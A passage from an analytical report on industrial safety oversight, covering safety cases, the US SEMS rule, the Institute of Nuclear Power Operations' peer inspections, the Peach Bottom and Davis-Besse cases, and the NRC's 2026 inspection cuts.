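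The evidence suggests that offshore work in Europe was safer than in the Gulf and that a demanding regulator probably contributed. It does not show how much the safety case added beyond the effect of more and better inspectors, because Britain recruited them at the same time.

### When the safety case becomes paper

A damaging example of a safety case that failed to protect people comes from the British military. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft based on a 1940s airliner design, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

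Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had not properly resolved more than 40 percent of the hazards. Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing and checking the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. They missed the danger, and the finished case reassured people who might otherwise have looked for it.

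Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies system safety, thinks the format encourages this mistake. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also found little systematic evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

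In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, warned Americans against adopting the safety case system, mainly on political grounds. Companies' safety cases are confidential, so workers' advocates and the public cannot easily challenge them. The regulator also needs enough experts to argue with a company's engineers about each installation, and American offshore regulators had far too few.

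Some of these problems persist in the North Sea. HSE (2025) lists recurring failures, including operators not complying with their own safety cases, particularly late in a platform's life. It also reports that the independent checks operators must arrange on safety-critical equipment often confirm only that the operator has carried out its assurance activities, not that the equipment is in good condition. This repeats, at the level of independent checks, the weakness Cullen found in the permit system, because a checker can confirm that a valve was inspected without looking at the valve.

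Defenders of safety cases have good answers to part of this criticism. No outside regulator could ground the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, commissioned its safety case and accepted it, whereas an offshore operator has to persuade a separate body that can stop its production. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focused on the main hazards and written by the people who operate the equipment. HSE's list also shows that its inspectors compare a platform with its paperwork, which the department's inspectors failed to do on Piper Alpha.

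Leveson's argument about bias is harder to answer, though it applies to most applications for approval, including prescriptive ones. BP's staff also had an incentive to describe Macondo favorably in their permit applications. A regulator can reduce the bias by assigning reviewers to find flaws in the argument, but this is expensive. Steinzor's point about staffing is the most important for any country considering the system. Understaffed inspectors can still check whether a required valve is there, but they cannot evaluate several hundred pages of reasoning about why a platform doesn't need one, and are likely to accept the reasoning because it is long and well presented.

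### The American management-system rule

American regulators considered something similar in the early 1990s, partly because of Piper Alpha. MMS wanted companies to adopt safety management programs that covered their whole operations. The American Petroleum Institute responded in 1993 with a voluntary recommended practice, and the agency relied on it for more than a decade.

In June 2009 MMS proposed to make only four elements of such a program compulsory: analyzing hazards, managing changes, writing operating procedures and keeping equipment sound. Companies objected that the voluntary approach was working. That September, seven months before the blowout, BP wrote to the agency that it did not support the proposal and that the industry's safety statistics showed the success of voluntary programs. BP then did at least two of the four elements, managing changes and writing procedures, badly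 at Macondo.

The government issued the final rule, called Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS), in October 2010, while the Gulf was still recovering from the spill. It went further than the proposal by making all 13 elements of the institute's recommended practice compulsory. A 2013 revision gave every worker the authority to stop unsafe work. It also required companies to involve employees in the program and to have accredited outside auditors lead the audits, normally every three years.

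Like the British system, SEMS makes companies manage their own hazards, but an operator does not have to persuade the regulator before it starts work. It adopts a program, has it audited and corrects the faults the auditors find. This is cheaper for the government, but the regulator sees the operator's reasoning late, if at all, and the audit may be the only time an outsider compares the program with the work.

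The National Commission had asked for more than this. Its recommendations, compiled in the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), included regular outside audits and a safety case, starting with rigs in at least 5,000 feet of water. It also wanted stricter prescriptive rules, at least as rigorous as those of other oil-producing countries. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommended a "hybrid" of a few prescriptive rules and a goal-oriented management system, with the regulator's explicit approval at critical points in building and sealing a well.

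The US government adopted the audits but not the safety case. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board urged it to require companies to show that they had reduced major risks to a level such as ALARP, but SEMS still has no such requirement. The SEMS rule survived the July 2026 merger of the Interior Department's offshore agencies, so its effect now depends on how the Marine Minerals Administration enforces it.

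## Industry peer oversight: how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

The rules that followed Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon depend on outsiders who can judge a company's safety work, and governments have often had too few of them. American nuclear utilities supply such people from their own staff. Through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), they pay for inspections of one another's plants and lend employees to carry them out. This peer oversight works alongside the NRC, which keeps the power to license reactors, fine their owners and shut reactors down.

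### Why the utilities founded INPO

In its first recommendation after Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, they did so out of self-interest, because one company's accident had damaged public trust in all of them and they could expect a second one to do worse.

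The utilities also had expertise the government lacked. Few people know how to run a reactor well, and most of them work for utilities at salaries a federal agency cannot match. INPO sets its pay by comparison with the industry's, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

INPO is a nonprofit company funded mainly by dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of the member utilities. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, such as scientists and educators, reviews its work but does not control it. The companies INPO inspects therefore set its budget and choose its head, which looks like a conflict of interest. The usual defense is that each utility wants INPO to be strict with all the others.

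### What "beyond compliance" means

The NRC checks whether a plant meets federal rules in specific areas, while INPO compares the whole plant with the best practice that INPO staff know of, which often goes further than the rules. In the earlier example of the slowing valve, an NRC inspector would have to accept every test result because all were within the limit, but an INPO inspector could ask why nobody had acted on the trend.

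INPO publishes its standards mainly as a set of performance objectives for 15 areas of plant operation, and also in reports on accidents and bad trends. In 2019, for example, it set a new standard for preventing loose debris from damaging fuel rods, according to INPO's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

INPO says that compliance with the two most serious grades of these reports is "mandatory", so "beyond compliance" means beyond compliance with federal law. The utilities have added a second set of rules, and a compliance culture could develop around those rules too. INPO knows about this risk and tries to reduce it through the way it inspects.

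### One evaluation from start to finish

As of 2010, INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and another third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest were utility employees who joined for that one visit and could not come from the utility under inspection. An inspector typically took part in four or five evaluations a year and so had seen other plants recently.

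The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent in advance, then two weeks on site. Inspectors looked at operations, maintenance and engineering, and at practices that cross departments, such as how the plant corrected its faults and whether it learned from events elsewhere. They watched operating crews handle simulated emergencies and, if the timing allowed, real startups and shutdowns. The licensing exams before Three Mile Island had shown that watching a crew at work gives better evidence of its competence than a license does.

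Writing the report took about a week, and the team might spend another going over it with INPO's president. INPO avoided a checklist format because it did not want managers to tick boxes. The utility's chief executive also hears the results at an exit meeting. INPO's teams often use this meeting to share impressions they cannot yet support with evidence, hoping that managers will act before performance suffers. A government inspector would find this harder, since a company can contest a citation based on a hunch.

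The plant then had to write down how it would address each problem. INPO followed up most closely at weak plants, and it could send specialists or arrange for another utility to lend some. INPO posted generally useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name.

### Grades, insurance and training

INPO gives every site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40 percent of sites had a 1 and 40 to 50 percent had a 2. Another 10 to 15 percent, or seven to ten sites, had a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

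At a conference usually held in November, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room, without their staff, and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterward, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone and did not mention the rest.

Grades like these put pressure on executives because their peers understand them. A chief executive can tell shareholders that a regulator is being unreasonable, but would have a hard time convincing 25 people who run reactors under the same standards. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." He said he always knew how his company's two reactors were doing, but knew less about its coal plants.

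The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, pays for plant damage, decontamination and the cost of power interruptions, and it charges less for plants with better grades. It requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight from another source. No utility has ever tried the second option, and if one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending its cover. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but leaving would be very expensive for a utility.

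Training gives INPO a third kind of influence, backed by some government authority. A separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, examines each utility's training programs and can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC has had its own training rule since 1993 and accepts that the board's standards satisfy that rule. The NRC can also send observers to the board's sessions. One former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

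INPO keeps its evaluation reports confidential, on the grounds that plant staff would otherwise stop talking frankly. But if its inspectors find a breach of federal rules, INPO alerts the utility so that the utility can report it, and must make sure the NRC is told if the utility does not. As of 2010, INPO and the NRC also met formally four times a year to discuss trends.

If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive goes first to the member's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

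### What has changed since 2010

Several of these arrangements have since changed. The older figures in the table come from the National Commission's chapter, and the newer ones come mostly from INPO's January 2025 account.

| | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Member utilities | 26 | 22 |
| Yearly budget | $99 million | about $110 million |
| Staff, including loaned employees | about 400 | about 375 |
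| Visits to each site | full team every two years | full review, with a smaller visit at the two-year point before the next |
| Renewal of training accreditation | every two years | every six years |
| Formal meetings with the NRC | four a year | yearly meetings of senior staff |
| Insurer's access to evaluations | could read the grades at INPO's office | receives copies of the reports |

The budget has grown by about 11 percent, while consumer prices have risen by roughly 45 percent. Since 2014 INPO has continuously monitored every plant using the data it receives, with one person following about six sites. By early January 2019 it had piloted a new evaluation process at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. The full team was on site for only one week, and a smaller group came back two weeks later to check the findings (USA Communications, *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie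 Island*, 2019).

Under the system INPO adopted in 2021, it sends a basic team of four for the visit between full reviews and adds people if a plant is doing badly. Full reviews, which INPO conducts to the standards of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, still use 18 to 25 people, so a good plant now sees a large team about every four years. INPO describes this as a way to concentrate on the plants that pose the most risk. This is sensible if decline shows up early in the monitoring data. But a plant's numbers can look good for years while a barrier is missing, and the large team was best able to notice that.

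### Shared fate in dollars

Shared fate is the condition in which one company's accident seriously harms every company in the industry. In nuclear power, part of this harm comes through the Price-Anderson Act, which limits reactor owners' liability and makes them share the cost of a large accident.

After an accident, the plant's own insurance pays first, up to $500 million. If damage to the public exceeds that amount, reactor owners split the excess equally among all power reactors of at least 100 megawatts, of which the Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95. Each reactor's share is called a retrospective premium because owners pay it after the accident. It is capped at $158,026,000 per reactor, of which the government can collect no more than $24,714,000 a year (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023)).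 The cap was $111.9 million in 2010, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013), a notice from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Suppose a utility owns six reactors, and another company's plant has a very bad accident. The two layers of cover total $500 million + 95 × $158.026 million, or about $15.5 billion. If the damage reaches that figure, the utility owes 6 × $158.026 million, or $948 million. A 5 percent surcharge for administrative costs, which Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023) describes, brings the total to about $996 million. The utility owes at most 6 × $24.714 million, or $148 million, a year, so it would be paying for more than six years.

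A smaller accident would cost it less. With $5 billion in damage, it would owe ($5 billion − $500 million) ÷ 95, or about $47 million, for each reactor, and $284 million for all six. An accident like Three Mile Island, where little radioactivity escaped, might not cost the other owners anything under the Act.

The utility owes the same amount however well it runs its own six reactors, even if every site earns a grade of 1. It can make the bill less likely only by making other companies' plants safer, which INPO lets it do.

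Still, avoiding the premium alone is a weak reason to pay for INPO. If members split the budget equally by reactor, a company with six reactors would pay about $7 million a year. For the avoided premiums to cover this, INPO would have to prevent one accident of the largest size about every 136 years. No American reactor has had an accident that large, so nobody can say whether INPO prevents them that often. Savings from avoiding smaller problems justify the dues more easily. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so avoiding one a year would more than cover that company's dues.

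The largest part of the industry's shared fate lies outside the Act, in the effect that an accident at one plant has on other operators. The National Commission thought Three Mile Island had kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, including those that had run without trouble.

### Peach Bottom

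In the 1980s INPO tried to get an unwilling member, Philadelphia Electric, to change. The company ran the Peach Bottom plant, which has two working reactors on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984.

The most detailed chronology comes from TMIA, a local nuclear safety campaign group critical of the company, and relies partly on press accounts of INPO's letters. At the end of 1985 INPO counted 431 shortfalls at the plant, 141 of them in how staff did their work. Its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, J. Lee Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low" and would stay so until Everett personally accepted the need for change.

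The NRC had no more success. It had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 over staff errors, and a senior official wrote to the chairman about the operators' "generally complacent attitude" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission). In June 1986 it imposed another fine, of $200,000, but in its regular assessment of the plant that month it praised the operators' positive attitude to safety. INPO's inspectors seem to have judged the plant earlier and more accurately than the NRC did.

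On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. Operators had been sleeping in the control room, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. The National Commission wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the order, but the NRC said it "no longer had reasonable assurance" of safe operation and pointed to inattentive operators (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988)). By then, INPO had spent more than two years pressing the company without getting the change it wanted.

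INPO visited again that October and found little sign that the company had held any senior managers accountable. In one control room, 22 of the 23 drawings inspectors checked were out of date. The company drew up a reorganization, and INPO convened an industry panel to review it. On January 11, 1988, Pate wrote that the plan would fail because "the same managers who have been ineffective in this area for years" would still hold the main jobs. He called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation.

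Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin, sent this letter to the NRC on January 29 and wrote in an accompanying note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin (1988)). He resigned five days later. The company announced a new president on March 7 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988)), and Everett retired in April. That August the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then the largest in its history, and the company decided not to contest it (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost about $300 million, according to a company spokesman.

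The case shows that INPO had the standing to blame named executives, which regulators rarely do, but that its criticism needed the backing of the NRC's power to keep the plant shut. Pate's letters of 1986 and 1988 made much the same complaint about the same managers. Between the two letters, the NRC had closed the plant, and the company was losing about $5 million a month on replacement electricity alone. The company also needed the NRC's permission to restart, which was hard to get while its own industry was calling its plan inadequate.

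Secrecy also caused trouble. Pennsylvania's governor wanted INPO's files on the plant so the state could judge whether the plant was safe to restart. After months of refusals, he issued formal orders for them in September 1988, and the company appealed. The state did not get access to confidential material until February 1989.

### Rees's argument

The best-known explanation of INPO's influence is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the industry after Three Mile Island. As the title suggests, Rees starts from the idea that every utility's future depends on the worst-run plant in the country. Morris similarly said that the industry knew "we sink or swim together."

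Rees infers from this that utilities have a reason to watch one another and to accept being watched. The first part of the inference is stronger. A company gains when INPO is strict with others, but it may still prefer to hide its own faults or, like Philadelphia Electric, try to ignore them. Utilities' dependence on one another gives them a reason to create an inspector, but keeping an individual company from evading it takes something more, such as the insurer's terms.

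Rees also argues that effective monitoring requires shared standards of good work. He traces INPO's standards largely to the nuclear navy, where many of its early leaders had served and where officers learned to take personal responsibility for operating a reactor. INPO's documents therefore describe what a good shift supervisor or plant manager does, as well as what the equipment must do. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, meaning that members of a small industry obey its norms partly because they belong to it.

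Peer pressure then enforces the norms. Executives who share them and meet the same few colleagues every year do not want to have to explain an INPO rating of 4. This depends on the community being small and stable, and in 2010 its leaders fit in one room.

Rees thought that INPO could not replace the NRC, and that the industry's self-regulation worked because the agency stood behind it. His main evidence was Peach Bottom. A utility that ignores its peers still faces an agency that can close its plant. INPO in turn gives the NRC's threats more weight, because a company cannot easily dismiss criticism from its own industry as bureaucratic.

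New companies may not fit this account. Dozens of firms are planning small reactors of new designs, and several have hesitated to join INPO. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026, though several others said they might. An adviser to one of the companies said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. A startup with no operating plant has less to lose from someone else's accident than a company that owns six plants, and companies whose reactors are all under 100 megawatts do not pay the retrospective premium. Established utilities would still suffer if a newcomer had an accident, so they depend on the newcomers more than the newcomers depend on them.

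The NRC is also planning to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." If Rees was right, that culture developed partly because the regulator was willing to close a plant, which Nieh's argument leaves out.

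## How far the Institute's record supports peer oversight

Ho Nieh defends fewer federal inspections by pointing to INPO, relying on the view that peer oversight made American reactors safer. That view combines three claims: the plants' performance improved, INPO caused much of the improvement, and the measures that improved reflect the risk of a severe accident. There is good evidence that performance improved, but much less for the other two.

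American reactors had about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985. By 2007, according to the NRC, that number had fallen nearly tenfold, and workers' radiation exposure to about a sixth of its 1985 level. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* puts the industry average at 48 percent in 1971 and about 90 percent in the decade to 2010.

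The accident record also suggests that the risk of a meltdown fell after Three Mile Island, though one accident is too few to be sure. American utilities had run reactors for only about 400 reactor-years before it. Since then, they have run roughly 100 reactors for about 45 years, or 4,500 reactor-years, without another meltdown. If the risk had never changed, the chance that the only accident would fall in the first 400 of 4,900 reactor-years would be 400/4,900, or about 8 percent.

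### What caused the improvement

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) is the most careful study of the years after the accident. It followed all 47 reactors above 200 megawatts that had entered commercial service before 1976, through 5,349 operating runs between 1976 and 1991. It estimated each reactor's risk of an unplanned outage while running, allowing for how recently the reactor had refueled and how long its previous outage had lasted. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The average run between outages doubled, from 26 days to 53.

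Two patterns suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island contributed to the improvement. Reactors usually improve fastest when they are young, but these improved fastest in their second decade, after the new training programs and control rooms had time to take effect. The worst plants also improved most. Of the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. David and colleagues think chance cannot fully explain this. Plants with unusually bad records tend to do better next time by chance alone, but plants with unusually good records would also tend to do worse, and they did not.

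The study cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Every utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no nonmembers to compare with. The NRC also introduced reforms that year, increased its inspections and, in the late 1980s, kept several plants shut for years. Between 1979 and 1988 the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 to 71, but both INPO and the NRC were pressing for better training. David and colleagues write that they cannot say definitively how much the reforms contributed. In the abstract they credit "NRC-led efforts".

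*Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment in stricter NRC regulation, because it led to a sudden and lasting increase in regulation. The accident could equally be called a natural experiment in peer oversight, because INPO began within nine months of it.

Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This appears to be a master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry, and joined it to an existing model of a utility. The simulation can show how INPO might help, by spreading lessons between plants. But its results depend on what the modeler assumes about how utilities learn, so it is weak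 evidence of what happened at real plants.

Market reform is another possible cause. When states restructured their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved and generation increased at these reactors after their sale, compared with other reactors over the same years. INPO membership cannot explain this difference, because the utilities that kept their reactors were members too.

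But market reform came too late to explain the earlier gains. An earlier version of the paper, Hausman (2011), dated the sales to the previous fifteen years, and the risk of an unplanned outage had already halved by 1991. Probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely each kind of failure is and what it would lead to, fits the timing better. The NRC began requiring it in 1988, and UCLA Anderson Review describes a study that found benefits from it at nuclear plants.

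Closing bad plants could also raise an average without any plant improving. This hardly affects David and colleagues' results, because they followed the same reactors throughout and only one, Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, never ran in the last period. But the NRC's figures to 2007 cover whichever reactors were operating each year, so closures may account for some of the later gains.

I think INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, mainly because the timing fits and the worst plants improved most. But nobody has measured that share, and the same evidence is consistent with the NRC having caused most of the improvement.

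### Whether fewer shutdowns mean fewer accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island began with an automatic shutdown, which equipment faults and operators' mistakes then complicated. The yearly risk of such an accident is the number of shutdowns a year multiplied by the chance that a shutdown leads to one. If that chance stays the same, a tenfold fall in shutdowns cuts the risk tenfold.

The chance may change, because it depends on faults that don't cause shutdowns. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the undamaged reactor there had the lowest outage risk of the 47 in David and colleagues' study, a quarter of the average. Yet it had the same valve flaw as the damaged reactor.

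Similarly, the outage risk at one Peach Bottom reactor was 46 percent lower in 1980–85 than before Three Mile Island, although INPO was already reporting serious problems at the plant by the end of 1984. INPO's judgment was a better guide to the plant's condition than the outage figures, which supports peer oversight but is also a reason not to use those figures to prove its value.

Radiation exposure and capacity factors are even less useful for this purpose. Lower exposure protects workers, but it is little evidence that the emergency pumps will start. Capacity factors mainly measure productivity, and a company can raise them by delaying a needed shutdown.

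### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. It was about 4 inches by 5 and went 6 inches deep, through the carbon steel to the stainless steel liner, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only the liner still held in the cooling water at that spot. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue in American commercial nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

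The leak came from cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid. Reactor cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode steel, and the NRC required plants to have a program to control this. The owner, FirstEnergy, had a program that required both cleaning and inspection. The NRC told the company that it had not carried out the program effectively and had missed several chances to find the damage. There had been evidence of the corrosion since at least 1998. FirstEnergy was therefore breaking a federal requirement even though it had a written program.

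The NRC did not catch it either. It had let the plant postpone a shutdown meant for finding cracked tubes. Notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that its staff believed dry boric acid was not corrosive, rated the risk to the lid as low and had not considered that the vessel might be breached.

INPO's view of the plant before 2002 is harder to establish because INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential. If it was visiting plants about every two years, as it was in 2010, at least one team probably went to Davis-Besse between 1998 and when the corrosion was discovered, but the corrosion continued. The NRC's task force concluded that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Sharing operating experience is one of INPO's main jobs, so the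 criticism applies to INPO even though the task force was speaking of the whole industry.

This failure weakens the argument that two overseers are much safer than one. Suppose INPO and the NRC each miss a declining plant one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in 25. But if they trust the same data from the owner and share a belief about boric acid, both may miss it nearly one time in five.

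FirstEnergy agreed to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the lid and changed the plant's safety culture. It also commissioned an outside evaluation from Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, the *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. But GAO found in 2004 that the NRC's own programs still had problems that both agencies had identified before the incident.

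The hole did not disrupt the reactor's operation, so a count of emergency shutdowns would not have revealed it, even as one of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world came close to failing.

### Japan's peer body before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear industry also had a peer body, the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. JANTI collected and analyzed operating experience, and its NSnet network had carried out peer reviews of nuclear fuel cycle companies. World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation* reports that JANTI had 123 member companies when the industry rebuilt it as the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI). JANSI (2020) says the industry modeled the new body on INPO to prevent another accident like Fukushima.

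At the time of the Fukushima accident, Japan's government regulator was weak and belonged to an agency that promoted nuclear power. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020) names the failure of the regulatory system as one of the accident's main causes. Yet an international review in 2007 had commended Japan's regulatory framework, according to the IAEA. Parliament replaced the regulator with an independent one in 2012.

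Japan's experience supports Joseph Rees's view that peer oversight needs the backing of a government regulator that can shut a plant or fine its owner if peer oversight fails. However, it doesn't show what an organization as demanding as INPO would have achieved there. The industry promised that the new body would have "independence and strong leadership", which suggests the industry thought the old one had lacked them.

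### Secrecy and industry money

Critics object that companies should not pay for their own inspectors or keep the results from the public. INPO defends the secrecy by arguing that plant staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly.

That is a good reason to protect what staff tell inspectors, but a weaker reason to keep a plant's grade secret for decades. Without the old grades, researchers cannot test whether a poor grade tends to come before trouble, which would be the most direct evidence of whether INPO's inspectors can spot a dangerous plant. The survey study described earlier was possible because INPO supplied the data and one of the researchers.

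Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that costs come down when companies help one another improve. David and colleagues' figures support his claim. The 27 reactors where outage risk fell significantly lost 125 fewer days of output a year to unplanned outages in 1986–91 than before Three Mile Island. Replacing that output would have cost about $48 million a year.

Safety and profit go together when a fault would otherwise stop the reactor. At Davis-Besse, the owner would have had to stop a working reactor to look for a fault that had not yet interrupted production. Industry funding is a bigger worry in cases like that, because the companies that fund INPO would also bear the cost of caution.

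### The NRC's inspection cuts of 2026

On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted to adopt a leaner program for inspecting operating reactors. Together with changes made in 2025 and separate changes to security inspections, the new program cuts baseline inspection, the minimum that every site receives, by 38 percent. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) gives the yearly total as 1,245 hours, down from 2,018. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell noted that the total peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a site between 2007 and 2012, about twice the new figure.

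The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) defends the change by saying that the plants have performed better since the current program began in 2000 and that some inspections took many hours and produced few findings. At least two resident inspectors will stay at every plant, and owners must still correct every violation. The 2024 ADVANCE Act and an executive order from President Trump had also directed the agency to reform its oversight.

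The NRC did not give its staff everything they proposed. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* sets out the decisions:

- The staff wanted to abolish the team inspection that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but every three years instead of two and with two inspectors instead of four.
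- The staff wanted a yearly engineering inspection, cut from 280 hours to 175. At Nieh's urging, the commissioners moved it to every three years.
- Inspectors will record fewer problems of very low significance.
- The staff can make most future changes without a vote of the commissioners.

Crowell and his fellow Democrat Matthew Marzano approved most of the package but wanted the engineering inspection to stay yearly. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) replied to the argument about findings. He wrote that most engineering findings are minor because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing rather than equipment that has already failed. He also wrote that the changes amount to "greater reliance on licensees", and asked the staff to review the NRC's agreement with INPO after a first assessment due in December 2028. Crowell described INPO's work as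 a complement to independent federal inspection, not a replacement for it.

Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, was harsher. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, quotes her comparing the direction of American policy to Japan's before Fukushima, when regulators in effect let the plant's owner police itself. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to lead to another major accident. Stephen Burns, another former chair, said a reduction was not wrong in itself but the agency would have to check its effects carefully.

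Macfarlane's comparison goes too far if she means only the inspections, since the NRC will still have inspectors at every plant and INPO is probably much stricter than JANTI was. Her concern about independence is more serious. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules and that the president fired a commissioner in June 2025. The NRC lost more than 10 percent of its staff in a year. Three current officials said the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, but David Wright, who chaired the NRC for most of 2025, told senators it does not "rubber-stamp anything". A regulator can inspect less and still be an effective backstop, but only if utilities believe it would close a plant against the wishes of an administration that wants more nuclear power.

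Another weakness in the NRC's reasoning is that the plants' good performance under the old level of inspection cannot show how they would perform under a lower one. Few findings may mean that a plant is well run, or that its staff prepare carefully because inspectors are coming. The new recording rules will also reduce the number of findings even if nothing changes at the plants, so that number will be a poor guide to whether the cuts did harm. Crowell asked the NRC staff to choose by the end of 2026 which signs would show that the changes had weakened oversight. That seems the right test, provided they look for things like untreated corrosion as well as emergency shutdowns.

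### Reactor start-ups outside INPO

INPO's record comes from companies that already run large plants, and many newer companies have not joined. Natura Resources was the only member among the nine firms in the Energy Department's pilot program. Of the other eight, only Oklo said in April 2026 that it hoped to join, perhaps as early as that year, and four did not answer Camacho's question about membership. The department wanted the pilot reactors to start sustaining fission by July 4.

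INPO's account is more encouraging. Its supplier program had 11 members, including established manufacturers such as Westinghouse and newer firms such as TerraPower and X-energy. Place said that INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five, and that together these were most of the leading firms. Many start-ups have designs but no reactor to inspect, so their absence in April does not show that they would refuse inspection later. Insurers may also push them to join, as they already do with utilities.

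Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, expects newcomers to question any cost that does not add directly to their profits. He said established utilities have seen INPO make their plants more reliable, but companies that have never run a plant are more likely to think of INPO as red tape.

The pilot program also weakens the backstop, because the Energy Department keeps sole authority to approve reactors for its own purposes. NRC staff may observe and comment. A company that wants to sell power to the grid will need the NRC's approval later, but until then a start-up could run its first reactor without joining INPO or holding an NRC license, overseen by a department whose mission is to advance nuclear technology.

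## Conditions for peer oversight: what happened when the oil and chemical industries copied it

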